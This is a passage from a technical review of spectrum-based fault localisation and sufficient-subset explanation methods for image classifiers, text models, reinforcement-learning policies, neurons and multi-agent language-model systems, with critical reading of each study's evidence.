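A more basic difficulty is that the classifier sometimes treated eyeballs as signs of cancer, and explanations from ReX and other tools included them. Blake and colleagues had assumed that the important features coincide with the radiologist's outline, partly because the network was trained on separate slices and so had to rely on the bright pixels of the tumour. This assumption fails when the network relies on an eyeball. An explanation that includes the eyeball is then the most useful one for a hospital, because it reveals the mistake, but it scores lower than one that leaves the eyeball out.

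*Explainable AI for the Classification of Brain MRIs* reports the same Dice scores for ReX and Grad-CAM as Blake and colleagues, down to the standard deviations, so it is probably the same experiment rather than a replication. It adds overlap measures and concludes, more cautiously, that ReX performs comparably to Grad-CAM, whereas Blake and colleagues call ReX the best tool on every measure.

Independent evidence is scarce. At least one of the tools' developers took part in every comparison above that includes DeepCover or ReX. Developers know their own tool best and usually choose the measures, so their results may be too favourable even when they report them honestly. Outsiders could check many of these results fairly easily, because the code for both tools and the networks and photographs in the 2026 study are public. They could also add DeepCover to the comparison with ReX.

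## Ranking words, actions, neurons and agents instead of pixels

SFL can also rank words, the decisions of a game-playing agent, neurons inside a network or steps taken by a team of language models. For each kind of element, the experimenter has to redefine what counts as present, what happens when an element is absent, and which outcome to trace.

| Element | Present | Absent | Outcome to trace |
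|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel or patch | It stays visible | A masking value replaces it | The network keeps its label |
| Word or line of code | It stays in the text | The text closes up, or a blank replaces it | The model keeps its answer |
| Decision in one state of a game | The agent follows its trained policy | A default action replaces the policy's choice | The agent reaches a chosen score |
| Neuron | Its activation exceeds a threshold | It stays below the threshold | The network misclassifies the input |
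| Step by a language-model agent | It occurs in the run | The run goes another way | The team fails its task |

Experimenters deliberately remove pixels, words and decisions, but for neurons and agents' steps, the main methods rely only on observing which neurons activate and which steps occur. Harmless elements can then score high because they accompany a faulty one, as line 6 did in the thirteen-line program.

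### Words and source code

Deleting a word brings its neighbours together, so they can form a phrase that the original text did not contain, whereas masking a pixel leaves every other pixel in place.

Take an invented classifier that labels "The meal was not cheap but good" as positive. Its rule is that a text is positive if it contains "good", unless "not" comes directly before it. An experimenter tries all 16 ways of removing some of the last four words, first by deleting them and then by putting a neutral blank in their place. The scores below are the share of variants that keep the label when the word is present, minus the share that keep it when the word is absent:

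| Word | Deletion | Blank |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.875 | 1 |
| cheap | 0.125 | 0 |
| but | 0.125 | 0 |
| not | −0.125 | 0 |

The rule does not use "cheap", but deletion gives the word a positive score because it helps separate "not" from "good". Without "cheap" and "but", the text becomes "The meal was not good", a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Deletion can therefore add evidence as well as remove it, much as a black patch may have made the white stork look like a black stork.

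Blanks keep the remaining words in position, but they are unusual inputs too. Some language models learn to fill in blanks during training, so a blank may disturb them less than a grey patch disturbs an image classifier. But a classifier built on such a model may have learned its labels only from complete texts.

Gaps are even more disruptive in source code. The elements may be statements, as in ordinary debugging, but the program never runs, so a statement is present if it appears in the text that the model reads. Deleting one bracket can stop a program from compiling, and deleting a variable's declaration leaves later lines referring to an undefined variable. A model trained on working programs then receives text unlike its training data. Removing whole statements avoids unmatched brackets but not missing declarations.

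Delta debugging can shrink texts as well as images. On the four words above, "not cheap" loses the label, "but good" keeps it, "but" loses it and "good" keeps it, so the search returns "good" after four runs.

A simpler alternative is the pruning pass, which here deletes one word at a time. Researchers have used both methods to shrink the inputs of text and code models. The order of deletion can change the result. If the experimenter tries deleting "cheap" first and "but" second, "but" has to stay, because removing it would leave "not good". "But" can be removed only after "not", so a single pass in this order leaves "but good", and it takes a second pass to reach "good".

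Prompts to language models are harder to test because the answer is free text and may vary from run to run. The experimenter has to decide when two answers count as the same, for example when they end with the same number, and then run each variant several times. Suppose the full prompt gives the original answer only 80% of the time. One changed answer after deleting a sentence is then weak evidence that the sentence mattered, but five changed answers in five runs would occur by chance only about once in 3,000 attempts. Methods that rule out a combination after a single test, such as BEN, are therefore not safe here.

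### Decisions of a trained agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards. Its policy is the function that chooses an action in each state, such as which way to push a cart so that the pole standing on it does not fall. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, conjectured that only a small share of a policy's decisions do better than a simple default action, such as repeating the previous action. Three of the paper's four authors also worked on DeepCover, and the method is similar:

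1. Start a run. When the agent first reaches a state, replace the policy's action with the default one with a fixed probability, usually 0.2.
2. Keep the same choice if the agent returns to that state during the run.
3. Record whether the run earned at least a chosen reward.
4. Repeat, for example 5,000 times.
5. For each state, count successes and failures with and without the policy's own action, using only the runs that visited the state. Then apply DeepCover's four measures.

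The experimenter sets the required reward so that successes and failures are roughly balanced, which does the job of DeepCover's feedback rule.

The printed definitions contain the same slip as the DeepCover papers, so a literal implementation would rank the least important states first.

A photograph always contains all its pixels, but a run visits only some states, so different states appear in different numbers of runs and the four measures can rank them differently. Replacing one action can also lead the agent to states it would not otherwise have reached, so states are not independent of one another, whereas ReX assumes that pixels are.

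Games also have far too many states to count one by one. For Atari games, Pouget and colleagues shrink each screen to 18 by 14 grey pixels and treat screens that then look identical as one state. For CartPole, they round the positions and speeds of the cart and pole.

There is no known correct ranking, so they test it by building a simplified policy that keeps the original decisions in the top-ranked states and uses the default everywhere else. They then measure how many states must keep their original decisions for the agent to regain 90% of its reward. These are some of the results, with a random ranking for comparison:

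| Game | States kept, SFL | States kept, random | Steps following the policy, SFL | Steps following the policy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Space Invaders | 30% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Phoenix | 30% | 92% | 97% | 92% |

The CartPole result is impressive because the agent needs its trained policy in fewer than a quarter of its steps. But the share of states can make a policy look much simpler than it is. In Space Invaders, the simplified policy keeps the original decisions in only 30% of states, but the agent visits those states so often that it follows the original policy in 93% of steps. In nine of the 17 Atari games where the simplified policy regained 90% of the reward, the agent needed the original policy in more than 90% of steps. In Phoenix, the random ranking did slightly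 better when measured by the share of steps.

The comparison also favours SFL, because Pouget and colleagues use whichever of the four measures gives the best result at each point. The gaps in CartPole and Pong are probably too large for this to explain.

In six other Atari games, the agent never regained 90% of its reward, even when it kept every decision in the ranking. It used the default action in any state that the test runs had not visited, which in Boxing was 75% of the states it met. Describing the state in a way that suits the game can help. When Pouget and colleagues described Breakout only by the positions of the ball and paddle, the agent needed the original policy in 41% of steps instead of 54%.

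The default action matters much as the masking value does for images. When Pouget and colleagues repeated the experiments with random actions as the default, SFL still beat the random ranking, and they judged that the choice did not affect their conclusions. But the share of steps that needed the original policy rose from 22% to 61% in CartPole and from 42% to 96% in Pong, and three games that had regained 90% of their reward no longer did. A state therefore counts as important when the original policy does much better there than the chosen default, and changing the default can change which states are important.

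The CartPole ranking does make sense to a person. The pole is upright most of the time, but the ranking gives the highest scores to states in which it is close to falling. Pouget and colleagues also compared this policy with a weaker one from a training run they had stopped early. The two policies chose the same action about 64% of the time overall but about 80% of the time in the top-ranked tenth of states. This suggests that the policy learned the most important decisions first, at least in this simple game.

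Later papers scored decisions differently. *Causal policy ranking* (2021) keeps the same kind of test runs but replaces the SFL measures with an estimate of each decision's causal effect. *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking* (2023) groups states and ranks the groups by statistical covariance, arguing that this describes importance more accurately than ranking states one at a time. Grouping could help when several decisions matter only together, which separate counts can miss.

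### Neurons that are active when the network is wrong

Ranking pixels shows which parts of one input led to an answer, while ranking neurons by their association with errors is meant to find faults in the network itself. Ranking neurons requires many different inputs with known correct labels, and the result does not explain any single decision.

*DeepFault* (Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen, 2019) counts how often each neuron in the hidden layers (those between input and output) is active when the network is right and when it is wrong. It then ranks the neurons by Tarantula, Ochiai or D*. D* is the cube of the number of errors with the neuron active, divided by the sum of the number of correct answers with the neuron active and the number of errors with it inactive. *DeepFault* analyses each class of image separately because images of the same class activate similar neurons.

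This procedure doesn't involve switching neurons off, so a high score may not indicate a fault. For example, if smudged digits are hard to read, a neuron that responds to smudges would often be active when the network makes a mistake, even if it detects smudges perfectly and has no influence on the answer. The counts can also be based on few errors. One of the networks correctly classified 96.6% of the 10,000 MNIST test images of handwritten digits, leaving an average of about 34 errors per digit.

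Eniser and colleagues tested the rankings by trying to provoke errors. They started with correctly classified images and changed the pixels slightly, by at most 10% of their range, in the direction that most increased the average activation of the suspicious neurons. If these neurons contribute to errors, the network should misclassify many of the changed images. The table shows the network's accuracy on these images for one MNIST network and one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs:

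| Network | Neurons excited | Tarantula | Ochiai | D* | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

On MNIST, all three measures picked neurons that caused far more errors than randomly chosen ones. On CIFAR-10, Tarantula and Ochiai still worked, but D* did no better than chance. In the largest CIFAR-10 network, D* mostly selected neurons in early layers, whereas neurons in later layers were more likely to change the answer when excited.

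Exciting one random neuron lowered accuracy from 1 to 0.59 on MNIST, so these networks were easy to mislead. Exciting ten random neurons lowered it less, probably because the method averages their gradients and unrelated gradients partly cancel. Suspicious neurons for the same class may push the pixels in similar directions, so it is fairer to compare one suspicious neuron with one random neuron, where the ranking still has a clear advantage.

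Eniser and colleagues conclude that the weights of these neurons are insufficiently trained. The experiment shows that the neurons influence the answer, but not that they are faulty. Even a neuron that correctly detects the shape of a 3 could make the network classify an 8 as a 3 if it is excited strongly enough. A more direct test would adjust the suspicious neurons' weights and check whether the network makes fewer mistakes on new images.

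Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that ranking individual neurons misses how a fault spreads from layer to layer, so their method, NP-SBFL, ranks paths of neurons. It uses layer-wise relevance propagation to find the important neurons in each layer, passing the output score backwards through the network and dividing it among the neurons that contributed to it. It then activates a suspicious path one layer at a time, keeping the path's earlier neurons active.

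With Tarantula, this method reached a fault detection rate of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault with Ochiai. However, ranking paths with Ochiai and using ordinary gradient ascent to excite the neurons gave 60.61%. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the new way of making inputs, and the figures do not show that paths are better than single neurons for finding faults.

Hashemifar and colleagues also point out that a misclassification need not mean a bug, because no network can guarantee perfect accuracy. A network that misreads an ambiguous digit may have no defective neuron to find, whereas a program that prints the wrong middle number must have an error in its code. Tools like DeepLocalize avoid this problem by looking for faults in how a network is built and trained, such as a learning rate that is too high.

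### Steps taken by teams of language models

Several language-model agents can share a task, with one planning, another searching the web and a third reading files. When the team fails, the developer has to find the decisive mistake in a long log. In an example from *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a team had to look up the volume of a fish bag in a paper about feeding a dragon. One agent searched the web with a poor query, repeated the mistake after the team made a new plan, and never found the right page. A language model given the log identified a different step as the decisive mistake, one where an agent tried to open a file and the log showed "file not found".

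Their method, FAMAS, assumes that the decisive mistake will often recur if the team tries the same task again:

1. Run the failed task another 20 times and record which runs succeed.
2. Use a language model to turn each log into a list of steps. A step consists of an agent, its action and the resulting state.
3. Group steps that mean the same thing but use different words.
4. Score the steps by how often they occur in failed and successful runs.
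5. Report the highest-scoring step from the original failure.

Runs naturally differ in which steps they contain, so no one masks anything. This is convenient but gives the experimenter little control. If every run fails, there are no successful runs to compare against, and Ochiai ranks a step only by how many runs contain it. A planning step that opens every run would then score at least as high as the real mistake.

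FAMAS multiplies the Kulczynski2 score by three factors. One rises with the step's share of everything its agent does, and another with the share of that agent's runs in which the step occurs. Together these two can at most quadruple the score. The third rises with the number of times the step occurs in the failed run. Under the published formula and settings, it multiplies the score of a step that occurs twice by about 7.6, whereas Kulczynski2 never exceeds 1. FAMAS therefore strongly favours repeated steps. That makes sense for a team of agents that keeps retrying a bad search, but it is more an assumption about how agents fail than a result of comparing runs.

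Ge and colleagues tested FAMAS on Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs in which human experts had marked the responsible agent and action. They compared it with GPT-4o, a language model that read the log and, in some versions, the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once, given the answer | 54.6% | 10.2% |
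| GPT-4o, step by step, given the answer | 35.0% | 19.7% |
| Tarantula | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| Ochiai | 54.4% | 21.7% |
| FAMAS | 57.6% | 29.4% |

Ge and colleagues attribute Tarantula's collapse to tasks with no successful runs. Ties probably contributed too, because Tarantula gives a score of 1 to every step that occurs only in failed runs, however many of those runs contain it, and a tie for first place counted as a mistake in the experiment.

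Plain Kulczynski2 found 39 of the 184 actions and FAMAS found 54. Ten of the extra 15 came from the 58 longer logs of hand-built systems, where steps have more chance to repeat. Without its repetition factor, FAMAS found 43.

FAMAS also had more evidence than GPT-4o, which was given only the failed run. Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4o, so its results are weak evidence of how well current models would do. With the extra runs, one FAMAS diagnosis took 105 minutes on average and up to 248 minutes for the most complex systems. With only five extra runs, FAMAS still found 46 actions on average, so a developer could save most of that time with a modest loss of accuracy. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes another way to use evidence from outside the failed run, by storing earlier diagnoses and reusing them when a similar failure occurs.

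*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which presents a competing tool, criticises spectrum-based methods for often overlooking fine details of meaning. The grouping step in FAMAS is an obvious place for this to happen. If it groups together two search queries that differ by one word, the counts cannot show that only one of them finds the right page.

Accuracy figures like these should also be compared with those of very simple rules. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. Most of those failures had no single fatal step because the agent gave up, and the labels marked where it did. When they replayed the runs, only 66 of 596 failures had a step that made the goal unreachable, and on these the rule did little better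 than chance. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule based only on a step's position. Ge and colleagues compared FAMAS with a random choice but not with such a rule.

Replaying a run with one step changed is a stronger test, because it restores the deliberate intervention that repeated runs lack. *ReplayRCA* (2026) scores a diagnosis by whether changing the blamed step has the desired effect, instead of comparing the diagnosis with a human label. The step need not be the earliest cause of the failure, since a later correction may also let the task succeed.

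Several of the researchers who developed FAMAS have since used counting to improve the written instructions, called skills, that guide a coding agent. *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillMorph, which runs each task three times and scores actions with a version of Ochiai. A successful run still counts against an action that introduced an error the agent later repaired, because good instructions would have prevented the error. A language model makes this judgement from the few steps before and after the action.

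SkillMorph combines the counts from different tasks, so an action that causes trouble in only one task scores lower. It also adjusts the counts after each revision. If the number of runs with evidence against an action falls from three to one, SkillMorph multiplies the new count by 2/3, since the last revision may already be working. A language model then finds and rewrites the instructions that led to the ten most suspicious actions.

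In one example, an agent imported a document through one database connection and searched for it through another, where the document was not visible. SkillMorph added a rule to use a single connection, and the agent then also succeeded on a similar task that was not used in the revision. On SWE-Skills-Bench, a set of software engineering tasks, the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 82.5% to 95.5%, and the share solved in all three rose from 68.0% to 88.4%. The best of four competing methods reached 92.2% and 84.9%.

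These results come from tasks that SkillMorph had not used for its revisions, so they are better evidence that the diagnosis is useful than agreement with human labels is. But the whole system produced the improvement, including the language model that finds and rewrites the instructions, and the comparison with other methods does not show how much the counts contributed.

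## What an explanation shows and hides about a model's reasoning

A sufficient set from DeepCover or ReX shows only that the network still gives the same label when all other pixels are replaced with one particular masking value. Chockler and colleagues point out that ReX tests this on the network itself, whereas LIME relies on its linear model. Any claim about why the network gave the full photograph that label needs further evidence.

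### A hat, two mistakes and a drifting airplane

In 2020 Sun and colleagues used DeepCover to explain why the network Xception had labelled a photograph "cowboy hat". The label was correct, but the explanation covered the person's face instead of the hat. They took this as a flaw in the network's reasoning.

The explanation shows that the face on a blank background is enough to produce the label "cowboy hat". It doesn't show that the network ignored the hat, because the hat might also be enough and DeepCover reports only one sufficient set of pixels. The network also has to choose some label for the face. ImageNet's standard thousand labels include none for a plain face, and photographs of cowboy hats often contain faces, so "cowboy hat" may be the closest label available.

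Editing the hat and the face separately would help to decide between these readings:

| Edit to the full photograph | Hat decides | Face decides | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the hat with hair, keep the face | label changes | label stays | label stays | label changes |
| Turn the head away, keep the hat | label stays | label changes | label stays | label changes |

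If the label stays the same when both edits are made together, something else in the photograph must be enough to produce it. The edits should look natural, since a black patch over the hat would bring back the problems of masking. The experimenter should also edit an unrelated area of the same size to check that the editing itself does not change the label. The test should be repeated on many photographs.

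The counterfactual method of Kelly and colleagues offers some of this control, because the user chooses the region to edit and the same settings always produce the same edit. They suggest using it to test whether changing one anatomical structure is enough to change a diagnosis. In one of their examples, the classifier had missed a tumour in a brain scan, and a small change to the image was enough to produce the label "tumour".

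Xception also gave two photographs the wrong labels, "wool" and "whistle". Sun and colleagues attributed these mistakes to similarities between the features that support the right label and those that support the wrong one. DeepCover located the relevant pixels, but a person judged the similarity. Suppose the pixels that support "wool" show an animal's curly fur. An experimenter could smooth the fur without changing the animal's outline and check whether the right label returns. The experimenter could also check, without editing any photographs, whether the network labels other curly-haired animals "wool" more often than smooth-haired ones, as it should if curly fur caused the mistake.

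In the third case, Sun and colleagues ran their tool after each iteration of training a network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The explanations for a picture of a cat increasingly covered the meaningful part of the image. Those for a picture of an airplane did too at first, but after the tenth iteration they shifted towards pixels that made less sense to a person. Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment several times, so the randomness of the masks is probably not the reason for the shift.

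The network may have begun to depend on the sky, it may have learned a second sufficient set while still being able to use the airplane, or its response to the masking value may have changed. To find out, the experimenter could save the network at each stage and test it on airplanes against unusual backgrounds and on skies with the airplane edited out. If the network has begun to depend on the sky, its accuracy on the unusual backgrounds should fall after the tenth iteration, and it should label more of the empty skies "airplane".

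In their 2019 paper, Sun and colleagues proposed stopping training once the explanations agree with human intuition. This rule is risky because it would select the version of the network whose explanations look best on a blank background, which may not be the version that works best on new photographs.

### Fifteen networks and the same photographs

If explanations reflect how a network works, they should differ between networks. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) tests this on 15 networks, three from each of five architectures. It runs ReX on 1,000 ImageNet images with the same settings, the same random seed and a masking value of zero. The correct labels were available for 500 of the images.

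The table's second column gives the range of the three networks' average set sizes, as a share of the image. The next two columns give averages across the three networks.

| Architecture | Average set size | Label correct | Label wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 5.0–8.1% | 6.2% | 8.8% | 88.0–89.4% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 6.1% | 7.9% | 89.0–89.4% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% | 11.8% | 13.1% | 87.2–90.0% |
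| ResNet | 13.4–14.4% | 13.4% | 16.9% | 82.8–84.2% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 23.4% | 26.6% | 80.0–84.0% |

The sets for the Inception networks were more than three times as large as those for ConvNeXt. Sizes also differed significantly between networks of the same architecture, except within Inception.

The sets also lay in different places. The study compared the most accurate network from each architecture on images that all five labelled correctly. Average Dice scores ranged from 0.14, between EVA and Inception, to 0.30, between ConvNeXt and ViT. Unequal sizes explain part of the low overlap. If a set covering 5.4% of the image lies entirely inside one covering 23%, the Dice score is only 0.38. Two sets of these sizes placed at random would score about 0.09 on average, so EVA's and Inception's sets overlapped only slightly more than they would by chance.

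The Dice scores between networks are well below the 0.56 to 0.78 that Chanchal and colleagues found when they changed only the masking value. Changing the network therefore seems to matter more, although the two experiments used different networks. Some of the disagreement may come from ReX's search, so it would be useful to compare two runs on the same network with different random seeds.

Networks whose explanations lie in different parts of an image may still depend on the same features. For a photograph of a seashell, most of the sets of pixels clustered around the upper part of the shell, but a ResNet's set lay elsewhere. The study used only the highest-ranked set for each network, so the ResNet might also recognise the shell from its upper part. Giving each network the pixels from the others' sets would test this.

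The sets were slightly larger when the network's label was wrong. After adjusting for differences between networks, the study estimates the increase at 2.6% of the image, with a standard error of 0.4%. It proposes using set size as a warning sign, which a user could check by comparing a new explanation with those from earlier correct and incorrect answers. But the difference is small compared with the variation between images, and the study acknowledges that its practical value may be limited. Some answers counted as wrong may be right, because ImageNet's labels contain mistakes.

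One of the mistakes was a grey fox that all the best networks labelled "hyena". The sets covered the middle and rear of the body but left out the tail, whose black stripe helps people recognise the species. The networks may still have taken the tail into account, because the sets are what is enough for the label "hyena" and would leave out evidence for "grey fox" even if a network detected it. A better test of whether the tail mattered would be to edit it in the full photograph and watch the network's scores for both labels.

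Masking could account for much of the difference in set size between networks. Nearly every image ReX creates is unlike the training data, and the study suggests that networks with small sets cope better with such images. It also suggests that very small sets may indicate overfitting, which normally means that a network has learned details of its training images that don't help on new ones. EVA and ConvNeXt had some of the highest accuracies on the 500 labelled images, which is evidence against ordinary overfitting.

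EVA and ConvNeXt-V2, the ConvNeXt version in this study, were first trained to predict hidden parts of images. This training on masked images may partly explain why they need fewer pixels. The study does not separate its effect from that of the architecture.

A different masking value could also change the order, because masking values affect set size differently across networks. Repeating the comparison with several masking values would show which differences persist.

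### When a few meaningless pixels are enough

Some sufficient sets contain nothing a person would recognise. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) argue that such sets reveal a real defect. In their terms, a network overinterprets an image when it finds strong evidence for a label in an area with no meaningful features.

Backward selection finds these sufficient sets of pixels. The search starts with the full image and repeatedly masks the pixel whose loss reduces the network's confidence least, replacing it with the dataset's mean colour. The pixels that remain longest form the sufficient set. For ImageNet, a faster version uses gradients to mask many pixels at a time.

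The sets were small and often strange. On CIFAR-10, less than 5% of the pixels were enough on average for 99% confidence. On ImageNet, about 9% were enough for 90% confidence, and these were often near the edges of the image. A set for "pizza" consisted mainly of the plate's outline and the table. A set for "giant panda" included bamboo, and the sets for "traffic light" and "street sign" consisted of sky.

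The opposing view is that these sets result from extreme masking and may show only how the network responds to mostly blank pictures, which it never receives in use. This is similar to the earlier objection to out-of-distribution images.

Carter and colleagues' main evidence comes from training new networks on the surviving pixels. They kept 5% of each CIFAR-10 image, about 51 of its 1,024 pixels, and blanked out the rest. These are the results for ResNet18:

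| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 95.2% |
| Full images | Selected 5% | 94.8% |
| Full images | Random 5% | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 95.0% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 51.3% |

Four people who tried to classify the selected pixels were right only 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Carter and colleagues suggest that people did better than chance because of colour, since blue sky makes an airplane, a ship or a bird more likely.

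The third row supports the opposing view. A network trained on full images does no better than guessing when a random 95% of an image is missing. The selected sets are rare exceptions that the search found among more than 10^86 possible sets of 51 pixels. Carter and colleagues distinguish them from adversarial examples, images altered to fool a network, because every remaining pixel keeps its original value, but blanking out 95% of an image is also a large alteration.

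The fourth row is the best evidence for Carter and colleagues. A new network trained on the selected pixels classified the selected pixels of unfamiliar images almost perfectly. It should not have been able to learn such a general rule if the pixels only triggered a peculiarity of one trained network. An Inception v3 network trained on 10% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77.5% for the ordinary version.

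A possible weakness of this experiment is that the positions of the pixels may reveal the label. If the search tended to keep pixels near the top of the image for airplanes and near the bottom for ships, a new network could learn the label from the positions alone. Carter and colleagues ran the search on the label that the original network had predicted, so the positions could not reveal the correct label when that network was wrong. They could still encode the prediction, which was right about 95% of the time. A control could train another network on images in which every surviving pixel has the same colour, so that high accuracy would have to come from the positions.

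The pixel sets also transferred poorly between networks that had already been trained. One ResNet18 classified its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained from a different random start, classified the same pixels with only 25.8% accuracy. New networks with other architectures could still learn from them. Carter and colleagues conclude that the photographs contain many patterns that predict the label and that each network learns its own selection. However, the results would be much the same if the positions of the selected pixels leaked the label.

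Carter and colleagues trained and tested networks with 20% of the pixels randomly blanked out. For ResNet18, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell by about one percentage point, but accuracy on images with blur, noise and similar damage rose from 75.1% to 80.4%. The sufficient sets also became larger. This fits the idea that reliance on small patterns makes a network fragile, although training with missing pixels might also help directly with noisy images. The larger sets are some evidence against the suggestion that EVA and ConvNeXt have small sets because they were trained on masked images, but the two kinds of training differ a great deal, so the suggestion may still be right.

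Carter and colleagues also found that sets were larger for correct answers than for mistakes, the reverse of the result with ReX. They required each set to reach a fixed level of confidence, whereas ReX required only that the original label rank first. The two studies also used different images, networks and search methods, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Until someone identifies it, the size of a set is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct.

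The evidence suggests that small groups of pixels in these datasets predict the label and that trained networks can respond to them, but it does not establish that the same pixels determine the label when the rest of the photograph is visible. Tests on whole photographs could settle this in particular cases. If the plate's outline matters for "pizza", the network should give that label to other food more often when it is on a round plate than on a square one. If bamboo matters for "giant panda", accuracy should be lower for pandas photographed without it.

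### What the position of a feature leaves open

An edit can confirm that a region matters without showing which information in it the network used. The fur in a picture of a cat has a colour, a texture and an outline, and masking removes all three at once. Carter and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that convolutional networks often rely more on local texture than on an object's overall shape. An explanation that highlights the cat therefore does not show that the network recognised the cat's shape.

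More selective edits can separate these properties:

| Edit inside the region | Mostly preserves | Mostly removes |
|---|---|---|
| Convert it to grey | Outline and texture | Colour |
| Cut it into small blocks and shuffle them | Colour and fine texture | Overall shape |
| Fill the outline with one average colour | Outline and general colour | Texture |

Kelly and colleagues' counterfactual edits transfer pixel values but not their arrangement. These edits can help test whether brightness affects the model's decision, though the shapes already in the scan may still contribute.

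An explanation also doesn't show how the network combined the features. Suppose one network detects an ear and a snout separately and answers "dog" if it finds both. Another has a single detector for a whole head, with the ear above the snout. If both networks need the two patches, they give the same answer to every masked variant. Their SFL scores, responsibilities and sufficient sets are identical, and further masking can't distinguish them. Swapping the positions of the ear and snout could, because only the network with separate detectors would still answer "dog".

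Networks can have similar explanations but give different labels. For one photograph in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, an EVA network gave the label "home theater" and a ConvNeXt network gave "television". Their sufficient sets were similar in size and position, so the difference must lie in how the networks processed those pixels. The same problem arises within one network. It may label two photographs "dog" from the head, but use the outline in one and the texture of the fur in the other. The selective edits above could reveal this difference if they affected the two labels differently.

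Knowing where a feature is also does not show whether it is a valid sign of the label in the real world. Carter and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that performed well but relied on rulers in the photographs. Dermatologists had included a ruler when they already suspected cancer. An explanation could highlight the ruler, but only someone who knew how doctors took the photographs could explain why it predicted cancer. A test set with the same pattern would not expose the mistake. The classifier would need testing on photographs from a clinic that uses rulers for every patient or for none.

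Methods that examine a network's internals can answer some of these questions. One is activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of the network into another. For the cowboy hat, it could work as follows:

1. Run the network on the original photograph and store its activations.
2. Replace the hat with hair in an edited copy, run the network again, and check that the label has changed.
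3. Repeat the run on the edited copy, but restore the stored activations in one part of one layer.
4. Record whether "cowboy hat" returns, then try other parts and layers.

If restoring a small group of activations brings the label back, the network probably uses that group's information about the hat. The experimenter can then examine what else activates the group and whether it plays the same role in other photographs. This would help show whether two similar explanations come from similar processing.

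A simpler method is a probe, a small model trained to predict a property such as colour from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Patching tests more directly whether the network uses the information, but it can create combinations of activations that no real photograph would produce, which raises a similar dispute to the one about unnatural images. Both methods need access to the network's activations, so they don't work in a black-box setting, and neither can establish whether a ruler is a valid sign of cancer.

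### What people do with a ranking

Ordinary debugging offers some evidence about how people use the ranked lists that SFL produces. In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), Parnin and Orso gave graduate students faulty versions of the game Tetris and of NanoXML, a library of about 4,400 lines that reads XML files. In the main experiment, 24 students had up to 30 minutes for each fault. Half used a list ranked by Tarantula for Tetris and ordinary debugging tools for NanoXML, and the other half did the reverse.

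| Task and participants | Average time with ranking | Average time without ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris, all | 12 min 42 s | 14 min 14 s |
| Tetris, the ten students who finished both tasks | 8 min 51 s | 14 min 28 s |
| NanoXML | 20 min 16 s | 22 min 30 s |

Only the difference in the middle row was statistically significant. Parnin and Orso conclude that the ranking helped the more experienced programmers with the easier fault. But they selected this group after the experiment, based on who had finished both tasks, so the evidence is weaker than if they had chosen the group in advance.

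Another ten students used the ranking for both programs. For five of them, Parnin and Orso moved the Tetris fault down from 7th to 35th place and the NanoXML fault up from 83rd to 16th. Neither change had a significant effect, and the students with the better NanoXML ranking were slightly slower. Groups of five are too small to rule out a benefit, but the students' behaviour suggests why rank might matter less than researchers assume. They jumped ahead in the list, turned back about ten times on average, and looked for lines that fitted their own ideas about the fault.

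Finding the faulty line was also not enough to understand the fault. In the records, ten students clicked on that line, but only one then stopped using the tool. The others continued for ten more minutes on average. Many students wanted to see the values of variables and why a line was on the list. Several gave up on the ranking after too many false leads.

The ranking did help in one unexpected way. Some students who worked without it made the Tetris failure disappear by changing the code that rotates the pieces instead of correcting the faulty setting that caused it. No student who used the ranking did this.

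Later researchers drew different conclusions about whether SFL helps. An experiment by Xie and colleagues suggested that SFL might weaken programmers' ability to find faults. In *“Automated Debugging Considered Harmful” Considered Harmful*, Xia, Bao and colleagues criticised this and other earlier research for using small programs and student participants. Their own experiment involved 36 professionals and 16 real bugs from four larger projects. Participants took 11 minutes on average to find and fix a bug with an accurate ranking, 16 with a mediocre one and 26 with none.

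Xia and colleagues made these rankings artificially. They placed the fault among the first five lines in the accurate version and between sixth and tenth in the mediocre one, then filled the other places with random lines that the program had run. Real SFL does not guarantee that the fault will rank this high, and the fault-free lines it ranks highly may be more convincing than random ones because they do correlate with failure. The experiment is good evidence that a short list containing the fault saves time, but it does not show that existing tools produce such lists.

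Li, Zhu and colleagues (2018) argue in *Enlightened Debugging* that SFL makes unrealistic assumptions about how developers behave. They propose a tool that changes how developers use the ranking by taking their feedback during the search.

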